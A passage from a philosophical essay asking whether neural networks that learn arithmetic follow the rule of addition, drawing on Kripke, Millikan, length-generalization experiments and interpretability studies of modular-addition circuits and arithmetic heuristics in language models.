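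Evolution did not select anyone for adding 68 and 57, so Millikan also has to explain how learning creates new purposes. A rat that falls ill after eating will avoid anything that tastes like what it ate. If it ate soap, it acquires the purpose of not eating what tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before and the soap was harmless. She thinks people come to mean *plus* in a similar way, through evolved ways of forming concepts and ordinary training in arithmetic. She leaves psychologists to identify those ways, so she does not show in detail why they lead to addition.

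### Which rule training selects

Training a network resembles this kind of learning, since the network's weights have their present values because earlier adjustments reduced its error on the training examples. Unlike the rat's way of learning, which got its purpose from evolution, the training procedure got its purpose from engineers. One could therefore say that the network's standard is only borrowed, but the network can still fail to meet it.

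The network in the earlier example was trained on 5,000 of the sums of numbers below 100. Those sums also fit a function that gives 5 for numbers from 100 onwards. On Millikan's reasoning, we should leave out the exception for large numbers because it did nothing to reduce the error. But training compared each output only with the answer listed for that pair, so "give the listed answer" also explains why the error fell, and it requires no particular answer for unlisted pairs.

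The choice between these descriptions seems to depend on what training built. If the network stored 5,000 separate answers, each one survived because it matched a single entry on the list. If it has one table of digit sums and a carrying step, its entry for 7 above 8 survived because it gave the right digit and carry in many sums, and the size of the numbers made no difference. Addition is then the better explanation, and a network that gets longer sums wrong is failing at addition, like the hoverfly at his blind spot. If the network averages the answers to neighbouring sums, training favoured it for staying close to those answers, and it is much less clear that a bad answer to 6,800 + 5,700 is a failure at addition. So Millikan's approach can favour addition over its rivals, but we can apply it only if we know how the network works.

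The standard also depends on the answers the trainers supply. If Smith had prepared the list, training would have favoured addition without carrying, whatever the engineers wanted. A language model first learns to predict text people have written, and if they often wrote 115 for 68 + 57, predicting 115 would count as a success. Later training that rewards correct answers applies a different standard to the same weights.

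### Reliability and mathematical proof

Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that however reliable a language model is, even if it gets every case right, its output would not give mathematicians the kind of justification that a proof gives. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, can show that a huge number is almost certainly prime. Its chance of error can be smaller than the chance of a mistake in a long published proof, yet mathematicians do not count the test as a proof. So reliability can't be what distinguishes a proof from other grounds for believing a result.

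Tanswell and Berg then use a version of Kripke's argument. A model learns from finitely many examples, so it may have picked up a concept that differs from ours in cases nobody has checked. It might give 2 + 2 = 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof. They do not claim that the model follows such a rule, or any rule. A random number generator could happen to print 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, but that would give us no reason to expect 16 next.

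The obvious reply is that human mathematicians also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such differences between people are rare and easily corrected. They say language models, by contrast, are already known to respond in strange and arbitrary ways.

This answer weakens their argument. They declined to rest it on the unreliability of present models because later models might improve, but later models might also stop behaving strangely. Much of the evidence they discuss concerns GPT-4 and older systems, and they acknowledge that newer ones do much better. If models came to diverge from us as rarely as people do, the argument would rest only on the biology and culture that people share, which seem to matter mainly as reasons to expect agreement.

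Mathematicians can also check what a model produces. Tanswell and Berg think this is harder than checking a colleague's work, because people are bad at watching for rare errors and a model may make errors where no competent mathematician would. A computer can check a proof in a formal language, but a model may mistranslate the proof into that language. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist they quote, says this problem doesn't arise if people have already stated the theorem formally, because the checking program will reject any bad proof of it, however the model came up with it. A deviant concept of addition then does no harm. But mathematicians get their justification from the checked proof, and don't have to credit the model with any rule.

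### Being corrected

Barman and colleagues see another difference between speakers and models. They take from Kripke the idea that a way of extending a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. A speaker belongs to that practice for as long as she speaks, but a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, a standard set of questions and answers, which they call a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases.

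They are right about benchmarks, since an answer key for 10,000 sums doesn't cover the next one. But they compare a model in an exam with a speaker outside one. A pupil in an exam also faces a fixed list of questions, and nobody corrects her until she has handed in her answers.

Outside the exam, a model receives many corrections, because training consists of them. This is similar to early teaching as Wittgenstein describes it in a remark that Ginsborg quotes, where the word "right" makes the pupil go on and the word "wrong" holds him back. Developers of language models usually add further training in which people rate the answers or a program checks them. The raters can reject an answer that no earlier record covered, so at this stage their corrections come from a continuing practice.

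Corrections made while a model is in use have less lasting effect. A user who gets 115 for 68 + 57 can object, and the model may then work out that the answer is 125. But its weights normally stay the same during a conversation, so the next user may get 115 as well. The correction lasts only if the developers use it in later training, whereas a pupil's corrections accumulate.

Tanswell and Berg say that more training helps with the cases it covers but is not a general fix. That is true, but no finite number of corrections would rule out every deviant rule for a pupil either. A more serious difficulty is that people also correct pocket calculators, by calling a wrong answer wrong and having the machine repaired. This shows that people hold the calculator's answers to the standard of addition, but it hardly shows that the calculator does. A pupil who has learned to add gives up 115 because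 she sees that it is wrong, and if her teacher objects to 125, she can check it and stand by it. A model that gave up 125 as readily as 115 would be responding to the objection, not to the sum.

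## How far correct answers must reach

Suppose a network trained on sums of up to 20 digits adds new sums of that size almost perfectly but gets nearly every 40-digit sum wrong. We could conclude that it never had the rule for addition, which applies to numbers of any length, or that it has the rule but carries it out badly on long sums, like a person who loses her place halfway through.

Researchers disagree about whether failure on longer problems shows that a model lacks the rule. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) holds that a network that has learned to add 16-digit numbers truly understands addition only if it can also add numbers with 100 digits, 1,000 or even a million. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) likewise takes failures on longer problems to mean that language models had not learned the general algorithm.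 By contrast, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that a model may know what to do at every step of a long task and still make a mistake, and that such mistakes do not show an inability to reason.

The strict standard can't be right as it stands, because hardly anyone could add two numbers of a million digits each by hand without a mistake. Its defenders would presumably excuse people because they fail from tiredness rather than ignorance. But then it matters why a learner fails, and we also have to ask why networks fail.

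The two positions predict different patterns of failure. If what the network learned depends on the lengths of the sums in its training, its accuracy should drop soon after the longest training length, and training on longer sums should move the drop. If it uses one procedure for every column and sometimes makes mistakes, it should occasionally make them on short sums too, and its accuracy should fall gradually as the sums get longer, with no sudden change after the longest training length.

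### Lining up the digits

Addition is a good test because a longer sum uses the same digits and rules as a shorter one, whereas a longer text to translate usually brings new words and subjects. Memorised answers are also little help, even within the training range, because there are about 8 × 10^39 pairs of 20-digit numbers and a typical experiment uses a few million training examples.

But longer numbers can also be harder for a network to read. A transformer takes in all its tokens at once, so it needs information about each one's position. Engineers usually tag each token with a string of numbers representing its position. In experiments on addition, they often also write the numbers backwards, so that the network produces the units first, as people do on paper. 68 + 57 = 125 then becomes 86 + 75 = 521.

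If the tags run from 1 upwards, the two units digits, 8 and 7, have tags 1 and 4, since the plus sign takes up a place. In a three-digit sum the units digits have tags 1 and 5, and in a 40-digit sum they have tags 1 and 42. The network therefore has to learn separately for each length which digits belong in the same column. A 40-digit sum also contains tags that never came up in training, so the network has learned nothing about them. A person adding two 40-digit numbers printed end to end on one line, without rewriting them, would have similar trouble finding the partner of the 23rd digit. Barman and colleagues note that testing on longer numbers measures both whether a network can represent the numbers and whether it can add them.

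McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, dealt with this by restarting the count at the beginning of each number, so that all the digits in a column share a tag. During training they started the count at a random point between 1 and 100, so the network trained on high tags even though no number had more than 20 digits. They trained small networks for a day on a single graphics processor and counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. On sums longer than those in training, with up to 100 digits, the new tags gave 92.9% accuracy. This rose to 99.1% when the network also applied the same layer repeatedly, which suits a task where every column needs the same treatment. The networks could add numbers of up to about 120 digits, which is roughly the highest tag used in training.

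Cho, Cha and colleagues (*Position Coupling*, 2024) independently arrived at much the same idea. Networks trained on sums of up to 30 digits got more than 95% right at 200 digits, the longest length tested. Those trained on up to 10 digits stayed above 95% only as far as 70 digits, and those trained on up to 20 reached 135. All of them had trained with the tags for all 200 positions, so unfamiliar tags can't explain why the 10-digit networks stopped at 70. This supports the view that what a network learns is tied to its training lengths, though only loosely, since the procedure works at seven times those lengths.

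The tags line up the columns but contain nothing about digit sums or carrying, which the networks had to learn from examples. A critic could object that lining up the columns is part of how people add, so the researchers supplied part of the rule. Cho and colleagues do describe their method as building the known structure of the task into the network. But children also get help with the columns, from teachers and squared paper, and we still say that they learned to add.

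McLeish and colleagues also report a more worrying finding by Zhou and colleagues, who trained networks of the same design several times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Some networks were nearly perfect on 100-digit sums, while others got every 90-digit sum wrong. If all of them could do the short sums, as seems likely, then learners with equally good records went on in different ways, as Kripke's sceptic said they might.

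### Learning from its own answers

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, extended addition to longer numbers without position tags. They trained a small network on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written backwards. The network then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, and the researchers trained it further on its own answers, without checking them. They repeated this with 18 digits, then 19, and so on. The network was still nearly perfect at 100 digits.

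This network never received a correct answer to any sum of more than 16 digits. Its ability to do longer sums must have come from what it had already learned and from a schedule that lengthened the sums gradually. This is some evidence that the original network had most of the rule. But the network never had to go more than one digit beyond its latest training, and it reached 100 digits only by changing its weights more than eighty times.

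The method can also reinforce mistakes, since the network learns from wrong answers as it does from right ones. When Lee and colleagues wrote the sums in the ordinary order, starting from 10 digits, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. Many of the wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. Accuracy then stayed above 98% up to 70 digits. For multiplication, they trained five networks and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. This raised the proportion of correct answers from 31% to 93.3% on problems that multiplied a five-digit number by a six-digit one. With both filters, networks that started from five-digit multiplication became nearly perfect at multiplying two nine-digit numbers.

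An answer that is too short suggests that the network misjudged when to stop, and is unlikely to come from an ordinary slip in adding digits. The network may make the same mistake on many sums. A filter can remove such answers, but only because the researchers knew that longer problems should have longer answers.

### Which rules a transformer can extend

Other researchers have asked which rules a transformer can learn to apply at every length. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) used RASP-L, a small programming language whose instructions match what a transformer can easily do. As Lee and colleagues describe the paper's conjecture, transformers are more likely to extend a rule to longer inputs if a simple RASP-L program can carry it out. Addition written backwards meets this condition because each new digit depends on only a few digits of the input. In the ordinary order, the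 first digit of the answer may depend on the last digits of the input. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 = 99,999, but 44,445 + 55,555 = 100,000.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) made the idea more exact with a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count positions and compare the counts. A C-RASP program can compute whether a string has more 1s than 0s. It cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, and transformers are known to struggle with parity. The paper proves that an idealised learner will extend to longer strings any rule that a suitable version of C-RASP can express. Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols kept high accuracy at up to 500 when the rule was in C-RASP.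 When the rule was outside C-RASP, accuracy fell steadily with length, whatever the random starting weights.

These results help with the dispute because they separate what a transformer can represent from what it tends to learn. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that transformers can in principle perform every task in an earlier set of tests, but they generalised to longer inputs on only some of them, largely as C-RASP predicts. Carelessness is a poor explanation for failures on long strings that are predictable from the type of rule.

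The theorems have strong conditions, however. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the idealised learner is a series of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that settle on one algorithm. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that the early guarantees held only in the limit and gave no figure for how long the training inputs must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee gave the first such figures, for certain transformers, in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025). They proved that a network extends a rule when its inner workings on short inputs can simulate those on long ones. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no method can calculate the necessary length for C-RASP in general, and some rules that transformers should eventually extend may require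 an astronomically large sample.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves a theorem that is directly relevant to quus. If two transformers store numbers with a fixed precision and give the same outputs for every input up to a certain length, they must also agree on every longer input.

The finite automaton that adds from right to left shows how this is possible, since it needs only two states, one with a carry and one without. If two machines with *m* and *n* states ever give different outputs for the same input, they do so within *m* + *n* − 1 steps, so two-state machines that differ must differ on some sum of three columns or fewer. The million sums of numbers below 1,000 therefore distinguish addition from everything else a two-state machine could compute. To compute a version of quus that diverges at the 57th column, a machine would have to count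 the columns, which takes more than two states.

So finite evidence can rule out every rival to addition if we know the learner is too simple to compute them. Kripke's point about breakdowns still applies, because this holds only for a machine in working order. Real transformers also pose a practical difficulty, since nobody can test every input even up to 20 digits.

### A test for slips

Even when we can't test every case, we can learn from how accuracy falls with length. Suppose a learner gets each column right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets a whole *n*-digit sum right with probability *p*^*n*. If *p* is 0.99, accuracy is 70% at 35 digits and 37% at 100. Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to calculate that the chance of success falls to a half after ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*) steps. This is about 69 steps for *p* = 0.99 and about 693 for *p* = 0.999, so a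 learner with a tenth of the error rate can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

We can therefore estimate *p* from short sums, use it to predict accuracy on long ones, and compare that prediction with the learner's actual accuracy. If the two match, the learner seems to treat the 50th column as it treats the fifth. If accuracy falls much faster than predicted, the learner's behaviour changes with length, and it may be following a different rule or no rule at all.

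The calculation assumes that all columns are equally hard, that one slip does not make another more likely, that the learner never corrects a slip, and that two slips never cancel out. Even with these assumptions, the curve doesn't identify the learner, as some invented examples show. The figures are for sums of random digits.

| Learner | 10 digits | 35 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds, slipping in 1% of columns | 90% | 70% | 37% |
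| adds, but always gets 7 above 8 wrong | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| adds, but slips more often in longer sums (0.5%, 1.75% and 5% of columns) | 95% | 54% | 1% |
| follows a rule that changes after 20 digits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| never carries | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

The learner that gets 7 above 8 wrong has a gap in its knowledge, but it scores the same as one that merely slips, so an examiner would have to see which columns go wrong to tell them apart. The learner that never carries, like Smith, also has a curve of the form *p*^*n*, with *p* = 0.55, the share of digit pairs that need no carrying. So a good match to such a curve shows at most that the learner does the same thing in every column, which might not be addition. A steep fall in scores doesn't show that the learner lacks the rule, because it may know how to add but become less reliable as the sums get longer.

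The networks with shared column tags do well on this test. An accuracy of 99% at 100 digits means about one error in 10,000 columns, and 95% at 200 digits means about one in 3,900. At those rates, short sums should be nearly perfect, and they were. But with accuracy this high, there is very little decline to examine, and the procedure could still stop working at some greater length.

### Routes and running totals

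Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for a different rule in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*. They trained transformers to write out a shortest route between two points on a grid map as a series of moves north, south, east or west. The transformers succeeded more than 90% of the time on maps for which training had included no shortest routes. But their accuracy dropped sharply on routes longer than those in training, even on the map used in training. The researchers had first trained them on much longer random walks, so the training data had already included long strings of moves.

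Tong and colleagues tested whether ordinary errors were adding up by cutting each long route into two parts, both within the training length, and testing the network on each part separately. For routes of 31 to 40 moves, it got both parts right 79.6% of the time. If errors were equally likely throughout, it should have got the whole route right about as often, but it did so only 53% of the time. When it got both parts right separately, it got the whole route right only 58.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for routes of 21 to 30 moves. Letting the network try ten times and keeping the shortest result raised its accuracy, but the same decline with route length remained.

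The researchers raised success on routes of 30 moves to nearly 90% by adding a few training routes with 32 or 34 moves, about 1% of the total. Adding a much larger number of routes with 22 or 24 moves made little difference. Once training includes routes of 34 moves, a route of 30 is no longer beyond the training range, so the improvement doesn't show that the networks can now go further than their examples, or that they already had nearly all of the rule.

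This makes it hard to attribute the failures to a constant rate of slips. The networks may have lacked a general rule, or they may have become worse at applying one. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows that the second can happen. They gave language models a list that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. To produce this result, a constant rate of slips would have to be about one in 22 turns, which is much higher than the model's first-turn accuracy suggests.

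Sinha and colleagues then altered the record of earlier answers shown to the models. When they filled it with wrong totals, the models made more new mistakes, even though each new step was judged only on whether it added the right number to the previous total. When they made the record entirely correct, very large models were still almost perfect on the hundredth turn. Much of the decline therefore came from earlier mistakes in the record. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this weakness. The best of these, GPT-5, could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% success. If its error rate per step were constant, that would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

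More recent models still fail abruptly on other tasks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro block-stacking puzzles and measured their size as the height of the towers times their width times the number of goals. The model found the best possible plan up to a size of about 40,000. Above that, it often failed completely, without a range in between where its plans only got worse. Judging by the table's figures, this looks like a rule that changes, but it might also reflect a limit on how much reasoning the model can fit in. We can't determine which from the scores alone.

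### People and long sums

People's error rate per step isn't constant either. In 1978 the psychologist Graham Hitch found that people adding numbers in their heads made more mistakes when they had to remember partial results for longer. Their accuracy would therefore fall faster than *p*^*n* on longer sums. Nobody concludes that they can't add, because the same people do much better with pencil and paper. Chomsky would say that their performance is limited but their competence is intact.

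But some people's mistakes do come from what they have learned. In 1980, John Seely Brown and Kurt VanLehn published *Repair Theory*, an explanation of children's mistakes in subtraction. One common mistake is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A child who does this gets 58 − 32 = 26 right, but also answers 26 for 52 − 38, where the correct answer is 14. An examiner who has worked out her method can predict her mistakes. Brown and VanLehn proposed that when a child's incomplete procedure gives her no next step, for example when she has to borrow from a zero, she makes a small change that lets her continue.

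A child who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger can do this with numbers of any length, so a rule's unlimited reach doesn't show that it is the right rule. She would do perfectly on a test with no borrowing and fail one where every problem requires it. We say she hasn't learned to subtract, although she applies her rule carefully and rarely slips.

Networks sometimes fail in a comparable way. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested language models on planning problems that required looking several steps ahead. Some models did clearly worse than random guessing on the deeper problems, which suggests that they were following a consistent but mistaken strategy. Some of the wrong answers lay on the correct branch but at the wrong step. The overly short answers in Lee and colleagues' experiments may have a similar explanation. A network also can't stop and ask for help when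 a problem goes beyond what it has learned, since its weights always produce some output.

Cho and colleagues assume that people can add numbers of any length because they understand the principle, while transformers usually learn to add only numbers up to the length they were trained on. They may be right about most adults, but they don't test people, and some people have learned a method that is wrong or incomplete. If we assume that every human limit is one of performance and every network's limit is one of competence, we decide the question without looking at the mistakes.

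A fairer test is whether either learner's failure disappears when we change the conditions but not what it has learned. Paper helps a person who makes mistakes adding in her head, but it doesn't help a child who takes the smaller digit from the larger. For a network, we change the conditions and keep the weights fixed. Sinha and colleagues' large models pass, because a corrected record improved their later answers without further training. Letting them write out their reasoning also helped, and without it none of them could add up more than six numbers in a single turn. Tong and colleagues' networks do not pass, at least with the remedies tried, because only new training examples greatly improved their performance on longer routes.

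This criterion probably gives the right result in clear cases, but it may be too strict for networks. An adult can also get better at long sums by practising keeping her place in a column, without learning anything new about addition. A network's weights hold both what it has learned about the rule and whatever helps it keep its place, so further training could improve either. To find out which had changed, we would need to know how the network produced its answers before and after the further training.

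## Whether one mechanism produces the answers

Researchers can examine a network far more thoroughly than the adder. They know every weight, can record what each part does during a particular sum, and can alter a part and run the same sum again. If they find one mechanism behind all the answers, the network passes Evans's common-cause test. Ross would still call what it does a simulation of adding, but the result matters to anyone who thinks a rule can be an inner state.

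### Finding a circuit and testing it

The main components of a transformer are attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and neurons, which then process the information at a single position. GPT-J has about 459,000 neurons, and usually only a small share matter for any one task. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable step of a computation.

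In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used a common method called activation patching to look for arithmetic circuits in language models. They took one problem, such as 226 − 68, and a second with a different answer, such as 21 + 17, and recorded the output of every part of the model during the second problem. Then they reran the first problem once for each part, replacing that part's output with the one recorded from the second problem. If this made the model less likely to answer 158, or more likely to answer 38, that part was helping to determine the answer.

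Researchers then test a candidate circuit by ablation. They replace a part's output with zero, or with its average over many problems, so that it carries no information about the current problem. If the circuit produces the answers, ablating it should spoil them, and ablating everything else should leave them mostly intact. Nikankin and colleagues found circuits in Meta's language model Llama3-8B that kept 96% of the model's performance, on their measure, when they replaced the other parts' outputs with their averages.

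A weaker method is to train a probe, a simple formula that predicts some fact, such as whether the sum is even, from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that those numbers contain the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore try to change the information and see whether the answer changes to match.

Interventions can mislead too. If a network has two ways of getting an answer, removing just one may not change the answer, whichever one it is, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Altering a part may also produce values that later parts never received in training, so that the network gets the answer wrong for reasons unrelated to what the altered part normally does.

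### A clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the clearest small case in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the hand goes past 12 and starts again. Their network had to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 100 + 50 is 37.

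There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of such numbers, and they trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of them. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same split, reports about 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs. Each number was a separate symbol with no digits in it, so the input didn't show that 57 comes after 56. The network could learn the order of the numbers only from the sums.

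The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late and sudden improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add by rotating. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. On a clock with 113 hours, each hour is 360 ÷ 113, or about 3.19 degrees.

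The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which give a point on a circle. It combines the angles *A* and *B* of the two numbers using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*.

It then gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and *A* + *B*. The cosine is highest, at 1, when the difference is zero, so the right answer should score highest. But on this circle a neighbouring answer is only 3.19 degrees away and scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 for a network with slightly inexact internal numbers to separate the two answers reliably.

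The network solves this by using five circles at once. On the first, moving from one number to the next turns the hand by 14 steps instead of one, and on the others by 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps. Counting all five circles equally, the scores work out like this:

| Steps per number | Right answer | Answer 1 too high | Answer 13 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.77 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.99 |
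| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | −0.21 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.49 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | 0.99 |
| Total | 5 | about −2 | about 1.5 |

Two of the circles can hardly distinguish the right answer from one that is 13 too high, but the other three can.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the network. Its error increased sharply when they removed any one of the five circles from the final scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five circles. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that the sines and cosines are only the means of calculation, and the underlying idea is to represent numbers as rotations and combine them.

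The same five circles produce the network's answers to the training pairs and to nearly 9,000 pairs that were not in its training data, which is very strong evidence that one mechanism is behind many answers. Behaviour alone could not have established this. The network has roughly 226,000 weights, enough to store a great many separate answers, and a network trained on all 12,769 pairs could get a perfect score by memorising the answers.

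But addition on this clock has only finitely many cases. Researchers can check them all, which rules out a version of quus that differs only in unchecked cases. They also cannot find out how the network would continue beyond those cases, because it has no symbol for numbers such as 113 or 200. A child who understands clocks can be told about one with 114 hours, whereas this network would need a new symbol and new angles for all the existing symbols. The network seems to have the whole of a finite rule, which leaves open whether a network could have an infinite one.

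### From memorised answers to a circuit

The network's training history also helps to separate the rule from its cases. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five circles throughout training by measuring how well the network did with only those circles, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the circles. By about pass 9,400 it had gradually shifted to using them, but its answers to unseen pairs had hardly improved. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only during the next 4,600 passes, as it discarded what it had memorised.

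The networks discarded the memorised answers only under weight decay, a common adjustment in training that steadily shrinks the weights, or a similar pressure. Without it, they never got past memorising. Weight decay favoured the circles because they could produce the answers with smaller weights than memorising required. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats such a network as containing two kinds of circuit, one that memorises and one that generalises.

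At pass 9,000, the network already had most of the mechanism for the rule, but the memorised material interfered with it. The network answered the training pairs well and the rest badly, so an examiner testing it then would have concluded that it had learned only the training pairs. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance fits this case unusually well, because performance improved when researchers removed the interference.

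Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, build a theory of understanding around changes like this one. They think understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when a single internal feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It understands the state of the world when it connects such features into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and learns a compact circuit that connects them.

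On this account, the modular-addition network has principled understanding of its small subject, while a table of 12,769 answers would have none. Compactness is a sensible requirement, because a mechanism much smaller than the list of cases can't be storing them one by one. But compactness doesn't settle which rule the mechanism implements. Smith's method of addition is more compact than the correct one because it leaves out carrying.

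### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks learn the same function differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a 59-hour clock. An ordinary transformer learned to add angles, as Nanda and colleagues had found. A network whose attention heads always gave both numbers the same weight learned another method, which the researchers named the Pizza.

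A clock face shows how it works. The point halfway between 9 and 5 lies on the line that runs through the centre from 1 to 7. So do the points halfway between 8 and 6 and between 12 and 2. All these pairs add up to 2 on a clock, where 14 counts as 2, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore get the sum from the direction of the halfway point, as if it were checking which slice of a pizza the point fell in.

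The method breaks down for hours on opposite sides of the clock. Both 10 + 4 = 2 and 9 + 3 = 12 have their halfway point at the centre, which is on every line. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite, and a network that used only one circle would often get these wrong. A Pizza network therefore combines several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three circles got them all right.

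"The Clock and the Pizza" describes some networks that ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method side by side, and others that used methods involving no circles at all. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned from the same training pairs. So an examiner can't tell from a network's perfect answers in modular addition how it adds. Similarly, Aquinas's astronomer and physicist have different habits, though both can prove that the earth is round.

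Whether these networks have different mechanisms depends partly on how much detail we use to describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm when described more abstractly. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together leave only one. This is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features of this kind in a network that learned modular addition from images.

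The abstract level seems to matter more for whether a network has a rule. Two children who add in different orders can both have the rule for addition. The detailed level matters for predicting mistakes, because only a Pizza network has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the clock.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, so there is less reason to expect a single tidy mechanism in them than in a model trained only on arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems with the four basic operations. The models read each number in these problems as a single token.

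In the middle and later layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to do each operation. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder. Nikankin and colleagues call such a pattern a heuristic, and they assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

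None of these neurons could solve a problem alone, but a few can do so together. Suppose that for the sum 68 + 57, one neuron supports every answer from 120 to 129, another supports odd numbers, and a third supports multiples of five. The only number all three support is 125.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this by removing all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fitted those neurons' heuristic fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems that fitted the heuristic because it also used other heuristics on each one. When they removed neurons of several types that applied to a particular problem, the model usually got it wrong. Removing the same number of unrelated neurons reduced accuracy much less.

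"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Unlike the clock algorithm in Nanda and colleagues' network, these heuristics did not replace an earlier method. Saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training show that the model relied on heuristics from the earliest stage at which it could do arithmetic well, and gradually developed more of them.

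They found that the problems the model got wrong were covered by slightly more heuristics, on average, than the ones it got right. The model failed on those problems because its heuristics gave the right answer too little support. Some heuristics also had gaps. A neuron might respond to most problems that begin with an even number but miss 226 − 68. A rule about even numbers would cover all of them, so these gaps are the best evidence that at least some of the neurons hold something less than a rule.

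Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns people would recognise. A model might organise its neurons by a principle less obvious to people, and would then look like a bag of heuristics to anyone who did not know the principle.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, also argue against a general algorithm, using evidence from multiplication. In 47 × 56 = 2,632, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6, and the first depends mostly on 4 × 5. The middle digits depend on several products and on carries. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on multiplications of three- to five-digit numbers. The models soon got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10% in the harder problems. Deng and colleagues conclude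 that the models first learn the shortcuts that need the fewest digits, then learn more complicated ones, but never learn a general algorithm.

Deng and colleagues did not look inside the models, and the pattern they found has another explanation. A pupil halfway through learning long multiplication would also do worst in the middle columns, because those have the most products to add up. The results are better evidence of the order in which the models learned the digits than of what the models had learned by the end.

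The models were also trained on altered rules, such as adding two numbers and then adding 15 more. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point from accuracy on ordinary addition, so a circuit for this rule might be as orderly as one for addition.

### Adding 36 and 59

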